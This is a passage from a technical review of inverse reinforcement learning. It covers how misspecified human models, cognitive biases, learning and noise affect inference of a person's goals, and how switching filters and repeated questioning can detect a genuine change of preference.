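| Sandwich | 4 | 4 | 25% |
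| Salad | 5 | 1 | 50% |

The fitted scores rank pasta first, although she would not have chosen it from the full menu in either year. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. Here, burger and salad would get wide ranges, a sign that something is missing from the data. But without the dates of her choices, this method could not show which of the two she wants now.

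Averaging is only one possible outcome. An observer choosing between two named doors cannot infer a goal halfway between them, and a filter that has assigned the old goal a probability near one may keep inferring that goal after the person has switched.

### How much harm a small error can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct reward function. They compare the person's real rule for choosing actions, given her reward parameters θ, with the rule assumed in the model. They measure the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to what the person does. The system infers whichever θ makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed rule.

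The first result is discouraging because a very small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any human model, any record of continuous actions such as steering angles, and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that margin of the model in every situation. Each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, yet the reward inferred from those actions using the model has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

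The proof constructs this person by adding a very narrow spike of probability around each recorded action. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ represents whether she prefers low or high numbers. Her true θ is close to 0, so she should prefer low numbers, but she greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. When she picks 1, the system infers a θ close to 1. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model.

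Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. Her bias would have to fall exactly on the actions that happened to be recorded and spare the ones right beside them. They therefore look for a condition that rules her out, and propose that the person's real rule and the assumed rule should both be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. They then prove that

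E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(real rule, assumed rule)]

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter and θ* the true one. The left side averages over the records the person might have produced, and the right side over the situations she meets. The limit on the squared error shrinks in proportion to the error in the human model.

Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. In a three-by-three grid in the paper's appendix, going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Hong and colleagues therefore also tested the relationship experimentally. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued distant rewards, and the system had to infer how much they valued reaching a goal. In the video game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged the physics or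 were still learning. In all of these experiments, small errors in the human model came with small errors in the inferred reward.

They also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these flights, then shifted the assumed human model in steps from near-perfect piloting towards the imitation. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation. This is encouraging evidence about real human errors, but the inferred goal was a single number in a game, and the researchers already knew its true value because they had set the task.

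### Why a changed goal falls outside the guarantee

None of these experiments included a change of goal. The thermostat example does, and it fails both of the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a single θ* that the system could identify from the record if it knew exactly how the person behaves. The person in the example has had two goals, so "the error in the inferred reward" is undefined until someone specifies which goal the system was supposed to infer.

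Suppose the goal to be inferred is her present one, 22 degrees, and the earlier evenings count as a quirk in how she behaves. The static model is log-concave, but she actually chooses settings by a mixture of old habits and new. If she chose 18 one evening, the probability of that choice falls at first as the supposed present goal moves away from 18, but then levels off, because she could still have chosen it under the old goal. Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of that probability to keep falling ever more steeply, so the condition fails.

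Even if the inequality applied, it would be little help. If the record contains 95 evenings at 18 degrees and only 5 at 22, the static model infers a goal of 18.2. That is very close to her old goal of 18, for which the model is nearly correct. But if her present goal is 22, the model is wrong about 95 of the 100 evenings, and its estimate is off by 3.8 degrees, just under the 3.85 that the inequality would allow. A static model of a person who has recently changed can therefore look accurate on every measure averaged over the record, yet be wrong about the few recent evenings that matter for predicting tonight.

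Knowing the date of the change would fix this, because the system could fit each period separately, and each fit would meet the conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) does something similar with a "greedy snake" on a 48-by-48 grid. Each time the snake reaches a reward, a new one appears at a random location. The snake's moves conflict over the whole record, but its moves toward each reward are optimal, and the method estimates that reward's location from them. The researchers supplied the times when the reward moved, which an observer of a person would usually have to infer.

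### When irrationality helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a system that knows a person's bias can infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. They simulated people with various biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, by altering the formula for the value of an action, one part at a time. In small random decision problems with enough data, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality did.

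Rational people with different wants often do the same thing, so their behaviour can reveal little about what they want. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whether she cared a lot about speed or only a little. Her behaviour yielded 0.004 units of information about her reward, out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so her behaviour yielded 0.70 units.

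The same mechanism works in a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. One reward is worth 4, but reaching it requires a detour around a hole. The other is closer and worth either 1 or nothing. A rational walker makes the detour in both cases, so her route doesn't show what the nearer reward is worth. A short-sighted walker, who looks five steps ahead, goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1. An observer who knows she is short-sighted can therefore tell from her route whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing.

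Now suppose the observer assumes instead that the walker is Boltzmann-rational. Such a walker would usually pass up the larger reward only if the nearer one were worth almost as much. So when a short-sighted walker heads for the nearer reward, the observer wrongly concludes that she values the two about equally. She actually left the larger reward out of her plan because it lay beyond her horizon.

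Across the random problems, assuming the wrong model of a person harmed inference of her goal far more than her biases did. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could leave the system worse off than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. But a model with the right type of bias was often good enough even if it got the strength wrong, and a model that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed none.

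Chan and colleagues did not simulate changing goals, but the example of the designer who changed her mind about grass suggests that the same may hold when goals change. A model that allowed for change gave her new view much more weight than static IRD did, even when the model's switch probability was ten times too low.

### Whether better models are enough

Hong and colleagues are optimistic that better human models will improve inference, even though perfect ones are out of reach. Their experiments support this, as does the finding that a roughly correct bias often suffices. The theorem supports it less firmly. A better model lowers an upper bound on the inference error, but the error itself can still rise for a while as the bound falls. The bound also depends on how the real person behaves, which nobody knows. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound where log-concavity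 fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to Hong and colleagues' use of the distance between reward parameters to measure error, because two tiny reward functions can be close together yet reward opposite behaviour. Their measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically and 1 when the rankings are opposite. By this measure, no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward can guarantee a good inference if the person's behaviour departs even slightly from the model. This includes Boltzmann-rational choice. A wrong β does no harm by itself, but an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor γ can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true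 one.

The result about the discount factor γ follows from a known ambiguity. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves behaviour unchanged because the additions cancel over time. If two people both discount by 0.99 and their rewards differ only by such an addition, they act identically, so a system that assumes 0.98 infers the same reward for both. But at 0.98 the additions no longer cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at every step. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the system can be far wrong about at least one of them.

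Hong and colleagues reach a milder result about discounting, partly because they assume that the data identify a single reward function, which excludes such pairs. Their bound also rules out very little. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a KL divergence of 400.

The pessimistic theorems describe what could happen, and real people may not have such awkward reward functions. Skalse and Abate partly agree. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that their proof about small departures from the model only shows trouble for reward functions very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. Excluding small reward functions isn't enough, however, because one version of the theorem covers any set that contains every reward function of some fixed size. A reward function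 can consist of large numbers that almost cancel and so express hardly any preference. A tighter restriction might work, but it must not exclude what the person really wants.

Newer theory gives guarantees under stated assumptions about the person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose the conditions in which an expert demonstrates a task, for instance by changing the friction of an object. Varying the conditions reveals parts of the reward that could not be inferred from a single setting. If the assumptions about the expert are wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. However, the expert has the same reward in every round. Someone who switched goals halfway would fall far short by either goal's standard,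 so the added error would be large.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also finds that the guarantee on the inferred goal depends on what is assumed about the human. Assuming only that the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero is not enough, because her choices may reveal nothing about how she ranks the options she rejects. Boltzmann-rational choices do reveal this ranking.

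Pessimists also object that nobody can check assumptions about the human model from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate cite an earlier proof that a system cannot learn both the reward and the human model from one record of behaviour just by preferring the simplest joint explanation. More of the same data doesn't necessarily help either. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), which concerns human feedback, considers two possible worlds that differ only in the cases where the feedback is misleading. With a limited number of questions, a system cannot reliably tell the worlds apart unless it can direct its questions to those cases.

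*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward, so that they can learn how rewards and behaviour are related instead of assuming it. The same approach could test a model of changing goals. Researchers could give people one goal, replace it at a recorded time partway through, and check whether the model identifies the new goal and the time of the switch. However, people may respond differently to a goal they are given than to one they arrive at themselves.

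## Telling a changed preference from noise, learning or bias

An observer that knew when a person's goal changed could fit a separate model to her choices in each period. Usually it sees only that she chose one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, and her goal may not have changed.

Suppose a woman orders a salad through her work canteen's app on Monday morning. On Tuesday she forgets to order and buys pizza at the counter. Her preference may have changed to pizza. Her choice may be noisy, because she likes the two about equally or wasn't paying attention. She may have learnt something, such as that the salads are stale. Or she may have a bias that reverses her choice while her tastes stay fixed, so that she wants salad when lunch is hours away and pizza when she can smell it. All four explanations fit both lunches, but they lead to different predictions about later ones.

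| Explanation | Next time at the counter | Next time she orders ahead | Effect of hearing that the salads are fresh again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference | Pizza | Pizza | None |
| Noise | Either, at the usual odds | Either, at the usual odds | None |
| New knowledge | Pizza | Pizza | She returns to salad |
| Bias | Pizza | Salad | None |

A long record of lunches bought at the counter would help to rule out noise, but it could never distinguish between a changed preference, learning and bias, because all three predict that she would choose pizza there. To tell them apart, the observer needs to see her choose with different information or further in advance.

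### Asking the same question again

One contrary choice is weak evidence of a new preference. Suppose the woman has preferred salad for months, picks her preferred lunch 90 per cent of the time, and has a 2 per cent chance each day of coming to prefer pizza. After one pizza, the probability that her preference has changed is 16 per cent, because a slip was more than five times as likely as a change. The probability rises to 65 per cent after a second pizza in a row and 95 per cent after a third.

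The order of a person's choices matters as well as how often they make each one. If they answer the same question ten times, five times each way, a single change of mind would put their answers in two unbroken blocks. Only 2 of the 252 possible orders look like that, so noise would rarely produce this pattern.

Asking twice in each session gives a more direct test. Suppose she picks option A with probability p in one session and q in another. Two answers from the same session differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), while two answers from different sessions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average within-session figure from the between-session figure leaves exactly

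(p − q)²

Someone who picks A 70 per cent of the time in both sessions contradicts herself 42 per cent of the time, both within a session and between sessions. Someone who goes from picking A 90 per cent of the time to 10 per cent contradicts herself 18 per cent of the time within a session and 82 per cent between sessions. These figures assume that she answers afresh each time instead of remembering what she said. A higher rate between sessions shows only that something changed between them, which could be her knowledge or her mood.

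She may also have had no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined people's ratings of chatbot answers, a kind of data that developers use to train language models. One person scored the same polite greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as answers with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of the 14, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only one case looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The researchers based these labels largely on the content of each exchange, reasoning that nobody has a real stake in a greeting,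 so the proportions depend on their judgement.

Changing the wording of a question can expose preferences constructed on the spot. In a second dataset, people rated pairs of requests that had the same meaning, and 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version. An observer who saw these two ratings on different days, without the wording, might infer that the person's values had changed dramatically. Repeating and rewording questions still won't catch someone who consistently misunderstands them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look stable.

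### When the person is still learning

People new to a task change what they do as they find out what works. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) builds this learning into IRL. For each candidate reward function, the method simulates a learner with that function and the person's experiences so far, then checks how well the simulation predicts the person's next attempt. The reward function stays fixed, but the simulated learner's estimates of each action's value change after every attempt.

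Their simplest example has two actions, which can be pictured as buttons on a machine. One button usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps them. Suppose a person values her favourite fruit at 1 and the other at −1, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. She knows nothing about the machine, so her first press is random and gives no evidence about her tastes. She presses the left button and gets an apple. She then presses left again with probability 0.73 if she prefers apples and 0.27 if she prefers bananas. An observer who starts at even odds and sees her repeat the press is therefore 73 per cent sure that she prefers apples.

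This works even when ε is one half and the choice of button has no effect on which fruit she gets. A person who already knew that would press either button at random and reveal nothing about her taste, but the learner reveals hers by reacting to the fruit she got. When the buttons are reliable, the informed person's first press is already evidence of her taste, and Giles and Chan found that she reveals more than the learner.

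They found a similar trade-off on a five-by-five grid with two rewards, a hole and slippery ground, where the observer had to identify the correct reward function out of 25. The learner was more informative when choices were fairly noisy (β = 2), and the experienced person was more informative when choices were reliable (β = 10). In small random decision problems, the learner's whole record carried more information than the experienced person's, even though each attempt carried less. An experienced person keeps repeating nearly the same best behaviour, whereas a learner also reacts to many worse outcomes and so shows how she ranks them.

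The observer gets this benefit only if it knows that she is learning. In the grid world, an observer that mistook a learner for an experienced walker assigned the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4 per cent, even after 181 attempts. Mistaking an experienced walker for a learner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did much less harm, which matches the earlier finding that a model with the right type of bias is often good enough even if the strength of the bias is wrong.

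*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also recovers a reward function from behaviour recorded during learning. Its method first imitates the learner's behaviour as it develops, then trains a neural network on those imitations to estimate the reward. The tests used simulated learners on simple motion-planning problems. Giles and Chan's learners were also simulated, and real people may learn quite differently.

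The timing of a change in behaviour can help distinguish learning from a new preference. In Giles and Chan's simulations, each new experience has less effect as experience accumulates, so a learner's behaviour changes most at the beginning and then settles. A preference can change at any time, even after years of practice. Letting people practise before recording them, which is already common in IRL experiments, therefore removes much of the ambiguity. Practice doesn't help when people are learning about their own tastes, as when someone tries an unfamiliar kind of music and finds that she enjoys it. Whether that counts as new knowledge or a new preference is partly a matter of definition, since she will play more of it either way.

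### A bias that looks like a change of mind

Standard decision models discount later rewards by multiplying by γ for each step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology, a reward's present value is instead

value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k = 1, and she can have a reward of 6 or wait one step longer for a reward of 10.

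| Steps until the smaller reward | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the smaller reward, 6 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Value of the larger reward, 10, one step later | 1.43 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

At five steps away and at one step away, she prefers to wait for the larger reward. When the smaller reward is immediately available, it is worth 6 to her and the larger one is worth 5, so she takes the smaller. The rewards and k have not changed. Discounting by a factor of γ per step can't produce this reversal, because the comparison is always between 6 and 10γ, however far away the rewards are.

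*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds hyperbolic discounting into goal inference. In its main example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way instead. This is hard to explain with a fixed preference, because she gave up the café, yet another branch of the doughnut shop was nearer to where she started. A "naive" planner would do it, because she prefers the café from a distance and assumes she will still prefer it when she is next to the doughnuts. A "sophisticated" planner with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

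The two planners differ in one term of the value formula. In the report's notation, leaving out γ, the value of an action at delay d is

Q(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + k · d) + E[Q(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where E is the average over what may happen next and a′ is the action she expects to take then. The naive planner predicts a′ using the delay as it looks from now, d + 1. The sophisticated planner predicts a′ using a delay of 0, since that is how the choice will look when she gets there. Both use d = 0 when they actually choose.

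Her planner type and her beliefs about the restaurants are unknown, so the observer puts a prior on every combination of rewards, beliefs, discount rate k, randomness and planner type, and updates them jointly using Bayes' rule. From the walk that ends at the doughnuts, and assuming she knows which shops are open, the observer infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist. The longer route may mean that she was avoiding temptation, or that she was heading for a noodle shop on that road without knowing it had closed.

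The researchers compared these inferences with those of human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier walks suggesting that she liked the café best. The judges rated four explanations, and gave the highest scores to temptation for the doughnut walk and to avoiding temptation for the longer one. Other judges saw only a single walk, were not told that she knew the area, and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program also favoured false beliefs and preferences in this case, because temptation explains these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

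In the last test, the walker went to a doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. A model without the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54 per cent of 50 judges agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, that could be an even split, so it is little evidence that people look beyond how often she chose each place. Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that the program is accurate, and Evans and colleagues list better standards as a priority for later work.

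Calling her choice of the doughnut a bias also assumes something about what she really wants, because the program treats the undiscounted rewards as her preferences. A model in which her tastes truly change whenever she comes near a doughnut shop could predict the same walks, just as a model can treat hunger either as part of the state or as a change of goal. An observer can still distinguish both accounts from a lasting change of preference by offering her the same two rewards at several distances. If she now values the smaller reward more than the larger one, she will choose it even from five steps away. If the reversal comes from discounting, she will prefer the larger reward again when both are far away, and may pay to have the tempting option removed.

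### Who should get the kidney

These explanations are hard to separate in real people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Volunteers made 60 decisions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. In the larger of two studies, the 52 people analysed went against their own usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on contested pairs.

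People took longer over these reversals than over their usual answers, which suggests they weren't being careless. Reversals were most common on pairs that a model of the person's own choices scored as nearly equal. A Boltzmann-rational person with fixed preferences would also reverse most often on such pairs, since a small difference in value makes either choice likely.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. Fitting a model to a few dozen answers introduces errors of its own, so they repeated the procedure with answers generated by a rule that never changed.

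| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of an unchanging rule | 88% | 89% |
| Two sessions of the same person | 81% | 80% |
| Two different people, all sessions | 75% | 73% |

In both studies, an artificial rule that never changed produced more than half of the apparent disagreement seen between a person's sessions. The remaining difference of about eight points is an upper limit on real change, because the rule also had no randomness. A person with fixed preferences but noisy choices would disagree between sessions more than the rule did.

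Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session again had 60 decisions, now about patients with eight features, such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list, children and past violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time.

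On average, people departed from their own more common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who answered at random in three sessions would do so only about 34 per cent of the time, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one. Reversals were more common on difficult pairs, among people who weighed more features, and after longer deliberation. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. These patterns are evidence against mindless clicking, but noise around a fixed preference also produces more reversals on close calls. Their score also combines reversals within a session with reversals between sessions. Each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so the data they released could be used to compare the two, as in the (p − q)² test.

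The models fitted to each session give better evidence of change. Two models of the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart in time. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but noise around a fixed preference should cause as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

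| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started by using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

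The last group looks most like people whose preferences are changing, but noise would also distort the fitted models most in this group. The measure of how much their weights shifted adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow, and estimation error adds to it.

Instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, but it predicted every group less well than the individual models did. Noise alone could explain these gaps, but it less easily explains why errors grew with time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least stable group rose significantly in three cases out of four. The rise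 was only a few percentage points and could just as well reflect practice at an unfamiliar task as a new moral view.

### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow some changes and ignore others. They call a change legitimate if it has a cause such as further reflection or experience, and arbitrary if it has one such as tiredness or a lapse of attention. These two categories do not match the four explanations one to one. Noise is arbitrary by definition, but learning a relevant fact is a legitimate reason to choose differently even if the person's underlying preference is the same.

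Some people came to rely on fewer features, but their choices alone can't show why, because different reasons could produce identical choices. They may have been tired and looking for a short cut, in which case the system should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought mattered, in which case the later answers are the better guide. The choices of someone who uses many features in every session are also ambiguous. If she hasn't formed a view yet, the system should keep asking. If she thinks each case deserves its own deliberation, the system could follow her present view and point out her inconsistencies.

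The cause of a change in behavior matters for prediction mainly because it determines how long the change will last. A system predicting how a tired person will answer tonight should account for her tiredness, even if a hospital should not build it into a rule for allocating kidneys.

Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, but their own data give some cause for caution. The people with the most stable answers relied on few features yet reported that more mattered, so their stated weights matched their choices less well than other groups' did. The study also lasted days and used hypothetical cases and members of the public, so larger changes might appear over months or among doctors who make such decisions for a living.

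### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

In a longer study, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to set realistic rates of preference change for a test of language models, and released 83,024 ratings. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and taking risks, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again.

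The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events with complete ratings that had happened or were under way, 17.5 per cent met this definition (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9). The ratings that moved changed by 3.6 points on average. The share of events that qualify depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 70 per cent at one point, 46 per cent at two and 7 per cent at four.

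The calculation does not allow for retest variation, the amount ratings would have moved over two weeks anyway. According to the appendix, the researchers excluded events that participants had cancelled or postponed, so these did not serve as a comparison group. A high threshold removes small fluctuations but may not remove enough of the noise. If each rating had a 13 per cent chance of moving by three points or more through noise alone, independently of the others, about 17.5 per cent of events would meet the definition even if no event had any effect. The reported 17.5 per cent is therefore the share of events followed by a large change, and the share that caused one could be much smaller.

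The ratings show some sign of more than independent noise. In the events that met the definition, an average of 2.6 ratings moved, whereas independent noise at that rate would give about 2.2. Such clusters would appear if events shifted related preferences together, but also if a minority of participants used the scale carelessly. The sample is also narrow, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

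Researchers could answer some of these questions with the released data. Ratings for cancelled events would show how much people's answers change when the planned experience never happens, although whatever caused the cancellation might also affect their preferences. The 52 recurring preferences offer another comparison, because most should be unrelated or only weakly related to any given event. Participants also forecast their own later ratings, and could explain any rating that differed from the forecast by two points or more. Those explanations might help identify learning, which is a plausible cause of change here because the planned experiences were new to the participants.

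A third rating would help most in telling a changed preference from noise, and the study followed the ratings linked to an event into later surveys. Suppose someone rates live music 3 before a concert and 6 two weeks later. If her preference stayed the same and the ratings differ only because of noise, the best guess for her next rating, knowing nothing else about her, is 4.5. If the concert gave her a lasting taste for live music, the best guess is close to 6. A rating that falls back could still reflect a real but temporary enthusiasm, so one person's three ratings would prove little. The average over hundreds of events could show how much of the change in ratings lasts.

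## Detecting a change of goal while the person is acting

A robot bringing sand to a mason has only seconds to tell from his movements that he has a new goal, while he is still acting on it. It also has to avoid mistaking a small detour, such as a step around a puddle, for a new goal and turning back. A researcher who wants to know whether a concert changed someone's taste in music has more time, and can ask again two weeks later.

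### The switching filter

Suppose a visitor stands in a long corridor with door A at one end and door B at the other. As in the earlier example, each step goes towards the door she wants with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. A static filter, which assumes that she wants the same door throughout, gives every step equal weight. If she changes her mind after ten steps towards A, the filter needs eleven steps towards B before it rates B as more likely than A. If she changes her mind after a hundred steps, it needs a hundred and one.

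A switching filter allows for a small chance at every step that the person has changed her goal. Before each Bayesian update, it moves a little belief from every goal to the others. With two doors, A and B, and a switch probability of 5 per cent, the belief in A becomes 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the old belief in B. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the new step. The same transition rule would repair inverse reward design, but there it would apply over months instead of footsteps.

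However long the visitor walks towards A, the belief levels off near 0.98, because the evidence from each step only makes up for the belief that has just leaked away. When she takes her first step towards B, the leak lowers the belief in A from 0.983 to 0.935, and the update lowers it further:

0.2 × 0.935 / (0.2 × 0.935 + 0.8 × 0.065) = 0.78

After a second step towards B, the belief in A is 0.43, so B becomes the more likely goal after two steps instead of eleven. The belief in A falls to 0.16 after a third step and 0.06 after a fourth.

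The leak also affects forecasts. An observer who is 98 per cent sure that she wants A now should be only 67 per cent sure that she will still want it ten steps later, because she has ten more chances to change her mind.

### Delay against false alarms

A filter that responds quickly to a change of goal also reacts more to a single stray step. Suppose the visitor still wants A and steps back only to let someone pass. The static filter's belief in A hardly changes, but the switching filter's belief falls to 0.78, and she has to take three more steps towards A to bring it back to 0.98. Two stray steps in a row make the switching filter favour the wrong door. Someone who strays on one step in five will take two stray steps in a row about once every 30 steps.

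A lower switch probability makes these false alarms rarer and real changes slower to detect.

| Switch probability per step | Highest belief in A | Steps towards B before B is the favourite | Average wait for that many stray steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9997 | 5 | 3,905 steps |
| 1% | 0.997 | 3 | 155 steps |
| 5% | 0.98 | 2 | 30 steps |
| 20% | 0.92 | 1 | 5 steps |

The waits are slightly overestimated, because mixed patterns can also cause a false alarm. With a switch probability of 1 per cent, for instance, two stray steps, one good step and two more stray steps are enough. A high switch probability is still right if the visitor changes her mind that often. If she switches on one step in twenty, the beliefs in the 5 per cent example are correct, and a lower switch probability would make the observer overconfident.

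A robot can also wait until its belief in a new goal is well above 0.5 before it acts. If it sets off for door B only when the belief in B passes 0.9, it reacts after four steps instead of two, but four stray steps in a row occur only about once in 780. Whether the extra delay is worthwhile depends on how bad a wasted journey is compared with a late one.

Stray steps come in runs during real detours, but all these figures are calculated as if each one were independent. Someone walking round a trolley may take four steps the wrong way for a single reason, and the filter counts them as four separate pieces of evidence that she has changed her goal.

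### How people judge a change of mind

People make the same kind of judgement when they watch someone turn round in the street. Baker and colleagues compared four models of this judgement. The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as noise. The changing-goal model is a switching filter. The subgoal model allows for a stop on the way to a final goal. In the last-move model, the walker is heading for whatever she most recently moved towards. This is the limiting case of a switching filter, where she is free to pick a new goal after every step.

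In one experiment, 16 people watched a walker, shown as a dot, move through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the walker had in mind at an earlier point on it. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths to the same endpoint, some of which made a detour through the same spot. They then judged whether the walker, starting from somewhere new, would go straight to the endpoint or pass through that spot first.

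The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, after a correction for the models' different complexity.

| Model | Present goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model predicted people's ratings of the walker's present goal only slightly better than the last-move model did, and a small set of clips accounts for most of the difference. In these clips, the walker went round the end of a wall although a gap offered a shorter way to goal B. Her next few moves suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since someone who wanted B would have used the gap, while the last-move model gave the two about equal probability. When the walker then turned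 towards B, people changed their answer at once, but the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. People therefore used the whole path but let strong recent evidence override what came earlier, as the switching filter does.

The fixed-goal model was much worse at inferring earlier goals because it assigns a single goal to the whole path. The changing-goal model can use the steps before and after a point to infer that the walker wanted A at that point and B later.

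The switching model's poor predictions of future paths reveal a weakness of switching filters. A person who stops at a letterbox every morning on her way to work has a plan with two parts, but a switching filter treats each stop as an arbitrary change of goal. It therefore predicts more arbitrary changes instead of another visit to the letterbox. The subgoal model predicts the visit, and it assigns the subgoal a higher probability when walkers who start from different places all pass the same spot.

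The best-fitting value of the switching parameter was 0.25 when people judged the present goal and 0.65 when they looked back. Baker and colleagues suggest that the backward-looking task may have encouraged people to infer changes. So no single switch probability fits both kinds of judgment, even for the same mazes. These correlations also measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, since the dots had no real goals.

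### Choosing a switch probability

An observer who has no idea how often someone changes goals can let the switch probability fall over time. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a prior under which the chance of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1). The probability of no switch in the first t steps is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

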